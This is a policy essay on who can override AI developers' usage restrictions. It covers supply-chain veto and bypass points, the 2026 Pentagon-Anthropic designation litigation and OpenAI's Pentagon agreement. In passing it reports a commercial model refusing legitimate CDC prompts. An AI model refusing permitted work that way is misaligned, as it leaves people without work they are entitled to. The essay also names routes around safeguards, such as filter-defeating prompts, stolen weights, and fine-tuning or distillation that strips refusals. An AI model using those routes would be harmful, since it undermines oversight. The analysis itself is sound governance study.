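# Who can override a developer's restrictions on an AI model, and which controls hold

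## The steps between a developer's restriction and actual use

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a general-purpose model and then decides who may use it and for what. A *restriction* is a developer's decision that certain people may not use a model, or that nobody may use it for certain purposes. Developers have prohibited, for example, weapons design, covert surveillance and use by customers in particular countries. But the developer is rarely the only organisation involved. A cloud company may run the model, a contractor may build it into a product, a reseller may sell access, and a government may regulate all of them or want the product for itself. Any of these can interfere with the developer's decision, and a user they all refuse may still obtain a stolen copy or go to a rival developer. Sellers of nuclear reactors, medicines and satellite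 links have faced the same problem. How much a restriction achieves depends on who else can refuse, who can overrule or get round a refusal, and what control the developer keeps once others have the technology.

The AI supply chain involves many organisations. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, ran an automated search through more than 13,000 public documents, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They describe the supply chain as a network because the same company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in the next. Their map leaves out private deals, and the terms between a developer and a large customer are often private. Still, one path through the network is enough to follow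 a single restriction, from the developer to a cloud provider, a contractor or reseller, a customer, and the final user.

### What a developer can restrict, and by what means

A developer can restrict who uses a service, what they use it for, or what the service can do. Anthropic restricts users partly by region. In September 2025, its notice *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any firm more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China, wherever the firm itself operates. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its late November 2026 version, forbids designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an example of restricted abilities in Google's image-analysis service, which could recognise only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities. Google also limited which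 customers could use that feature.

The easiest way for a developer to impose restrictions is by contract. A *usage policy* is the part of the contract that lists prohibited uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions, of which Anthropic's policy named 69 and OpenAI's 46. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited disinformation, but only seven named weapons and seven named surveillance, though a general ban on violence or illegality may cover some of those uses. A contract term doesn't change what the model can do, so it works only if someone notices a breach and acts on it. Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its access or end it. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

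*Technical safeguards* limit what the model does, whatever the customer has signed. They include refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters that block certain requests or answers, and monitoring. These safeguards can block uses that the contract allows. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, and it lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. A forbidden use that looks like ordinary office work may also pass every filter, which is probably the more serious problem.

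A developer can also keep the *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training, to itself. Anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. In a *hosted deployment*, users never hold the weights and instead send requests to computers that the developer or its cloud provider runs. Shevlane called controlled, arm's-length arrangements of this sort *structured access*. They need use controls, which govern who may use the system, for what, and with which abilities. They also need controls on modification and reproduction, since users could otherwise get around the use controls. Users could do this through *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model that can add abilities or strip out refusals, or through *distillation*, training a second model on the first one's outputs so that it copies the first one's abilities.

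Shevlane argues for hosting by pointing to an alternative that failed. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot, DialoGPT, published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could then do anything with the model, while the rest could not use it at all. Withholding information cannot separate good uses from bad ones when both rely on the same information. A hosted service can separate them, at least roughly, because the developer sees the requests, can cut off people who break the rules, and can change the rules later. A developer loses this control once it hands out copies of the model or the weights leak, because it cannot take the copies back. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied had openly released the weights of their main models, so they had little beyond a licence to enforce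 their usage policies.

Critics can fairly object that structured access concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate access and set standards for who gets which abilities. He also suggested that developers could deny access to governments that want AI for political repression. Both may be good ideas, but they conflict when the government that sets the standards is also the customer the developer wants to refuse.

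Last, the supplier can refuse renewals, new versions or support. How well this works depends on *continuing dependence*, the user's need for the supplier's later service, fuel, updates or parts. A hosted user depends on the supplier for every request, while a user with its own copy of the weights depends on it only for the next model and can keep using the old one for quite a while. Suppliers who expect to have little control afterwards may ask beforehand for an *end-use assurance*, a buyer's promise about what it will do with the technology. Like other contract terms, this promise can be enforced only if someone notices a breach.

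### From the developer to the final user

The developer can first refuse to sell or release the model. A state with legal authority over the developer can overrule its decision by ordering it to supply the model or forbidding it to do so. A customer without such authority can only bargain, though that may be enough. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor its restrictions to their public mission, where it judges the remaining limits adequate. The Pentagon has pressed for wider terms for Claude, Anthropic's model. A developer that freely agrees to wider terms has changed its own restrictions, so nobody has overruled it.

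The cloud provider is an *intermediary* between the developer and the final user, and it has its own rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS applies its Responsible AI Policy to those models, and the customer may also have to accept the model seller's licence, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Either company can therefore refuse a customer, and neither can require the other to serve that customer.

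The cloud company and the developer do not see the same evidence, however. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days to search it for abuse, though some enterprise customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS may have people review what the software flags, and it may suspend a customer, but it does not share the stored material with the model's developer. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, in a copy from January 2025, are consistent with this. They say that AWS tells Anthropic how much a customer uses the service and whether harmful content has turned up, but does not pass on the content. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS's interpretation of its restrictions on Bedrock.

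Further along, a contractor or reseller can turn customers away, and a contractor can also narrow what its product does. With a hosted model, the contractor has no authority to loosen the developer's restrictions. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's baseline rules outrank the application builder's instructions, which outrank the user's. That hierarchy protects much less once the contractor holds the weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model, and such a company may be able to train the baseline rules away.

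Contract terms also tend to become less strict when a model is sold through another company. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both the customer and the customer's users to follow the usage policy, but the January 2025 Bedrock terms required only that the customer make "reasonable efforts" to ensure its users complied. The version of Anthropic's terms that US federal agencies accept when they buy through the reseller Carahsoft limits an agency's duties under the data-processing addendum to those in federal law, but keeps the clause on the usage policy. Klyman could not establish how much such partner contracts alter developers' policies in general.

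The customer, such as a ministry or bank, decides which of its staff get access and can forbid uses that the developer allows. The final user can decline to make the request, although a superior can give the job to someone else. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. A recipient may be able to complain or sue afterwards but cannot refuse at any step in the chain. The same paper argues that no single entity controls the whole chain.

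### Veto points, override points, bypass and substitution

The term "veto point" comes from political science. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, asked why doctors' opposition had stopped national health insurance in Switzerland but not in France or Sweden, when doctors in all three countries had a legal monopoly on practising medicine. Swedish doctors were the scarcest of the three and far better organised than the French, yet they had the least political success. Immergut's explanation was that a law must pass through several successive decisions, and the political system determines where it can be blocked. Swedish governments had secure majorities, so parliament did not overturn their decisions. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no such majorities, and Swiss opponents could force a referendum. To block a law, a group needed access to one of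 these veto points, whatever its size or wealth.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, shifted attention to the actors who can block a change, rather than the places where it can be blocked. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences diverge, which implies that a new veto player who wants the same things as an existing one adds little difficulty. In AI, requiring approval from a cloud provider that shares the developer's interest in a sale may do little to raise the chance of refusal.

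In both theories, a constitution or a party system determines who holds a veto. A commercial supply chain doesn't guarantee anyone a veto, and describing how a refusal fails there requires a few more terms. A *veto point* is a place in the chain where one actor's refusal is enough to stop a use. An *override point* is a place where an actor can make a use happen, or stop one, against the developer's decision. A *bypass* is a route to the use that avoids the actor who refused, such as a leak or a false account. *Substitution* means getting the same use from another supplier after one has refused.

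In a hypothetical case, a developer forbids the use of its hosted model to pick out travellers for questioning at a border. A contractor has built the model into software for a border agency that wants to use it for this purpose. The cloud provider notices and closes the contractor's account. The provider is a veto point because the software can reach the model only through the provider's computers.

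The government now invokes an emergency law that obliges both companies to serve the agency. That law creates an override point, because the developer's model does the work despite the developer's known objections. An authority that forbids a sale the developer wants to make is also at an override point. Suppose instead that no such law exists, and an official opens an account in a travel agent's name and sends the passenger lists through it. The official has bypassed the developer without overruling it, and the developer can close the account if it finds out. Or the agency drops this developer and signs with a rival whose policy does not mention borders. This is substitution. The first developer's restriction has held, since its model screens nobody, but the travellers still face questioning. Better identity checks would have helped against the false account, but not against the emergency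 law or the switch to a rival.

### The arithmetic of consents and routes

A little arithmetic shows how refusals add up and how openings undo them. All the probabilities are illustrative, and none comes from data.

Suppose a use needs the consent of the developer, the cloud provider and the contractor, and each independently refuses with probability 0.2. The use goes ahead with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so the three parties stop about half of such uses even though each usually consents. If the applicant can ask each party again after a refusal, and the second answer is independent of the first, each party refuses both times with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The probability that the use goes ahead then rises to 0.96³ ≈ 0.88.

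Each alternative route to a model makes a restriction less likely to hold, because a user needs only one. Suppose a user could reach the developer's model for a forbidden purpose through a government order, a false account, an unauthorised reseller, a prompt that defeats the filters, or stolen weights. If each of these five routes is independently open with probability 0.1, the restriction holds with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

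*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom can act alone. If each of N agents mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability p, at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, that probability reaches about a half with four agents. The paper also treats a group in which any one member can block an action as formally the same case with the sign reversed, so the same calculation covers both consents and routes.

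The result changes a good deal if the user is powerful, for example if the government-order route is open with probability 0.8 and the other routes stay as they were.

| Routes to the forbidden use | Probability that the restriction holds |
|---|---|
| Government order 0.8, four others 0.1 each | 0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.13 |
| Government order 0.8, four others closed entirely | 0.20 |
| Government order 0.4, four others 0.1 each | 0.6 × 0.9⁴ = 0.39 |

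Making identity checks, reseller controls, filters and security for the weights all perfect gains seven percentage points, while halving the chance that the order succeeds gains 26. Most of the measures a developer can take by itself are in the first group.

The least trustworthy assumption is that the steps are independent. Public policy scholars debated this decades ago, after Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied the probabilities of successive approvals and made the success of any US federal programme seem paradoxical. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depended on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. Both objections also apply to this kind of calculation for AI restrictions.

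In practice, one cause can open several routes. A government that can compel the developer can often compel the cloud provider as well, so one order can override both companies' refusals. Anyone running stolen weights avoids the developer's account checks, filters and monitoring. Users also differ in money and determination. Suppose half of them are determined and find each of the five routes open with probability 0.19, while the other half are casual and find each open with probability 0.01. The restriction then holds against 95% of the casual users but only 35% of the determined ones. The overall rate is 65%, higher than the 59% for users who all find each route open with the same average probability of 0.1, even though the restriction is weaker against determined users.

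A user who finds one route closed can also turn to another, so closing the false-account route may raise the chance that someone steals the weights. If a developer closes the smaller routes one at a time, even the seven points in the table probably overstate the benefit until the last of those routes is closed.

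## The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude

In the calculation above, a government order weakened a restriction more than all the other routes combined. In February 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with such an order. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions for the military but insisted on keeping two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision. The Pentagon responded by banning Claude from its systems and telling its contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

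### How Claude reached the military

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. One contractor that worked with Claude was Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the armed forces.

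The government expanded its purchases from Anthropic after vetting the company. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare applied to the Pentagon throughout this period. Judge Lin found no record that anyone at the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

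Anthropic had already loosened its other terms for these users. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's partners permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. A government customer might want special terms because the ordinary commercial model can refuse prompts its work requires. In 2025 the model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), until Anthropic and its partners arranged access that suited the agency's work. Government lawyers later cited those refusals against Anthropic, though nothing in the record indicated that the CDC had thought them malicious or disliked the solution.

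### From the Maduro raid to the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language about those two by email.

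Amodei gave both practical and principled reasons for keeping the limits. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Better models could eventually remove the practical objections but not the principled ones. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

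On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic put these reports into the court record. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

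The evidence about this exchange is thin. The record Judge Lin reviewed does not establish whether the Anthropic executive who spoke to a contractor was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about legality or morality, or about something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote that the contractor's existing terms clearly permitted it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. So the raid did not test either prohibition. The Pentagon was apparently alarmed that a supplier had asked about a particular operation at all.

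Six days after the raid, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Its section on responsible AI was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum extended the demand on Anthropic to all suppliers and made it harder for Michael to grant one company an exception. Over the following weeks, both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for red lines against AI abuses within democracies and gave an interview to the New York Times, while the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

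Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

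Amodei refused on February 26. In a public statement, he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that applied even to an army base's caterer that used Claude to write menus. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within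 hours, and the Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting Anthropic off within days.

Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

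### What Anthropic could see and enforce

Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, contrary to Michael's memorandum. Anthropic's role ends when it provides a model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and the model is static from then on. The company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and third-party cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it.

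Anthropic monitors commercial Claude live and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited form of this monitoring. Software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. The usage policy for military work is, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". In practice, this arrangement is much closer to handing over the model's weights than to hosting the model.

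Most of these facts come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the result. They are credible because the Pentagon, which uses the systems and had reason to contradict him, produced no evidence against him. Michael swore on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

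Press coverage of the raid, however, quoted a source who said that Anthropic did have visibility into the military's use of Claude. This claim deserves less weight than sworn evidence that held up in a lawsuit. The two accounts may also be compatible, because the court found only that Anthropic lacked *direct* visibility, and a contractor can tell its supplier what a customer is doing. The exchange with Palantir fits this explanation, since Anthropic would have had less need to ask if it could read the military's prompts.

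If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance in breach of the contract, Anthropic might never have known. It could have acted only if somebody told it, and then only by enforcing the contract or withholding the next version. The disputed clause still mattered, partly because the contractors between Anthropic and the Pentagon had also agreed to it and would have risked a breach of contract by ignoring it.

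### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes at once. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, goes back to a 2010 law about sabotage of sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under it.

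Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. But on September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 law over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent.

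The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this as a law about covert acts and hacking, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean no more than arranging, operating or controlling skilfully, and "deny" to mean no more than declining to grant or allow.

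On that reading, the definition can cover a supplier that has no bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The two rulings are compatible, at least on the definitions.

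The two courts disagree more directly over what Anthropic could do to the military's systems. Judge Lin treated the fact that the models are static as nearly decisive. She answered the fallback argument, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version, by saying that the Pentagon tests each version and controls its deployment. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. The D.C. Circuit majority thought future versions were the central issue. It reasoned that even if Anthropic had no kill switch, the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

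The majority's concern about dependence is valid, but it applies to every developer that sells to the Pentagon. A military that wants current AI needs the supplier's next model, and testing can only sample what that model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Neither description distinguishes Claude from its competitors. Anthropic differed in openly refusing the contract term. Treating that refusal as a security risk requires assuming that Anthropic would enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, and the record before Judge Lin contained no evidence that it had done so or planned to.

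The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and their findings on this point are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

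The best evidence for the majority's view is that Hegseth made his threat conditional on Anthropic's signature. This suggests that Anthropic would have received the same threat if it had stayed silent, and would have escaped it by signing. Judge Lin doubted that signing would have been enough, because the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. The best evidence for her view is the breadth of the punishment. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the president would ban Claude at agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth would forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Lin was reviewing those wider orders as well, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much easier to explain without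 a wish to retaliate.

Both courts considered whether the Pentagon should have tried a less intrusive measure. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had only asserted that none was available, although section 3252 required him to tell Congress which ones he had considered. When the department said that ordinary purchasing rules would not address Anthropic as a subcontractor, she pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracting with excluded companies. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted "a clean break" as a reasonable alternative to the delay and expense of reviewing every contractor's use of Claude.

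Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon gave it no hearing before the designation. Judge Lin held that this violated due process because there was no emergency and a hearing could have corrected what she called "a core misunderstanding" about how the technology works. The D.C. Circuit held that the department's need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic afterwards. The majority added that any procedural error was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. The six-month phase-out and Michael's email of March 4 make the urgency hard to believe.

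Together, the rulings leave the exclusion under the 2018 law in force and strike down the rest. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against all commercial activity with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute authorized that order. She did not require anyone to buy Claude. Other parts of the government had meanwhile kept dealing with Anthropic. By April, according to news reports in the record before her, the National Security Agency had begun deploying the company's newer model, Mythos.

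None of this made Claude do anything that Anthropic had forbidden. The exclusion overrode Anthropic in the opposite direction, by stopping military uses that the company permitted and contractors wanted to continue. It also pressured Anthropic to change its terms. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its Pentagon-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026 as a whole. More than a hundred corporate customers asked it what the measures meant for them.

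### Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Henderson argued that the majority had read the word "manipulate" out of context. In the 2018 law, it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges commonly interpret a general word at the end of a list in line with the specific ones before it, and Henderson concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deceptive means. She said Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions.

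She also said that a company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This may be the ruling's most important consequence for AI developers. If declining to allow a use counts as denying a product's function, then any supplier with an enforceable usage policy fits the definition and is protected only because the Secretary has not chosen to apply it. The majority could reply that the law still requires the Secretary to find a national security risk and that courts can review the finding, though a court that defers heavily on national security will seldom overturn one.

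Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Judge Lin's ruling. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while statements by members of Congress point to a narrower purpose. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that a week after the petition, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials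 and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case.

The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, and the exclusion stands until it acts. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-executive rulings. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

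### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about who should set limits on the military's use of Claude, and has little to do with sabotage. Americans elect the president, Congress writes the laws that bind the military, and courts can enforce them. Anthropic's executives are unelected and lack the classified information they would need to judge whether a particular use is justified. If each supplier attaches its own limits, a commander may have to check several private policies before acting, and companies can change those policies. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But having to make such a call, even rarely, would be a serious problem in a fast-moving attack.

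The majority raised a version of this concern. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Because the models are static, Anthropic cannot deliberately shut them down. But their training could still lead them to refuse a request at a bad moment. The CDC encountered such a refusal in much calmer circumstances, although it was using the commercial model.

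The argument from democracy is weaker for the phrase "all lawful uses". The executive branch usually makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not caught up with AI. Congress could settle the matter by writing rules for AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such a law would have a much better claim to democratic authority than a contract clause that one cabinet secretary imposed by memorandum.

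Anthropic's argument starts from a company's freedom to decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. The developer also knows how its model fails, and Amodei based his case against autonomous weapons on this. The refusal still left the military free to act, since Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Amodei offered to help with the move to one of them, which meant giving up the contract to keep the restriction.

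The strength of this argument depends on the alternatives. If only a few companies make the best models and they all refuse the same use, their private decisions amount to a national policy that no legislature chose. Anthropic also wanted to keep selling, but under conditions, to a customer whose contractors had already built Claude into their systems and could not replace it quickly. That gave the Pentagon a reasonable interest in settling the terms before it became more dependent.

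These considerations give the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to do so. They don't settle whether it may also penalise the supplier it drops. If it may, a developer is free to refuse only if it can afford to lose far more than the disputed contract.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel supply?

Carrying out the other threat of February 24 would have overridden Anthropic's restrictions more directly. Hegseth never did so, and neither court had to decide whether it would have been lawful. Judge Lin mentioned the threat mainly as evidence of pretext, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security days before the government called the company a danger.

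Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Whether these powers would have given Hegseth what he wanted depends on exactly what he ordered.

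He could have ordered Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov without the two prohibitions. This would have required no engineering, because the prohibitions existed only in the contract and the Pentagon already had the model. The government would argue that a power to compel acceptance of a contract is of little use if the supplier can attach whatever conditions it likes. Anthropic would argue that the Act determines whose order comes first and does not let the buyer rewrite the terms. The Act's regulations partly support Anthropic's argument, since they let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

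A usage policy that applies to every customer looks like an established term of sale, but the government could reply that the terms were negotiable, because Anthropic had already tailored its policy for the Pentagon and offered to remove most of what was left. The words about allocation "conditions" would also help the government. There is little to go on, so the outcome of such a case is uncertain. A court that deferred to the executive as the D.C. Circuit majority did might well have let the order stand, at least during the litigation.

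An order to train a new Claude to do tasks the current one refuses would be harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and Anthropic could say that it has never sold such a model. It could also object under the First Amendment that the government was forcing it to build values it rejects into its product, although courts have not settled how far training a model counts as speech. The government would also depend on unwilling engineers to do the work well. The Act might therefore have freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's restrictions on the existing Claude but still left it to negotiate for a new one.

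## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the supply of substitutes

The Pentagon had less need to compel Anthropic because other developers were willing to supply it. Late on February 27, hours after the ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said it included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". The clauses that OpenAI published the next day let the military use the models "for all lawful purposes", much the wording Anthropic had refused. To prevent the uses it opposed, OpenAI relied heavily on technical safeguards that it runs itself. Its conditions therefore differed from Anthropic's, although Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) called them "functionally identical".

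### How OpenAI built the agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. Anthropic had insisted on the first two.

OpenAI hosts its models only in the cloud, so the military gets no copy to install on an "edge device", a computer aboard a drone or other equipment. The models keep their safety training, and OpenAI also runs classifiers, smaller models that monitor the main one and may block it. OpenAI calls these safeguards its safety stack and says it has full discretion over them, including the right to update them. Some of its engineers and safety researchers hold security clearances so they can work with the system. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*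 (2026) describes a contract amendment, dated February 27, allowing OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

### Which limits go beyond existing law

OpenAI has published only parts of its contract with the Pentagon. Some of the limits OpenAI describes would disappear if the government changed its own rules, but the government would need OpenAI's agreement to change others.

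| Limit | Does it go beyond existing law? | Who could loosen it without OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | No | The Pentagon, for the parts that rest on its own policy |
| No high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires human approval | No | The Pentagon, for the parts that rest on its own policy |
| Intelligence work must follow the listed surveillance laws and orders | No | Congress, the president or the Pentagon, depending on the rule |
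| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (added in March) | Yes | Nobody, but the Pentagon interprets it first |
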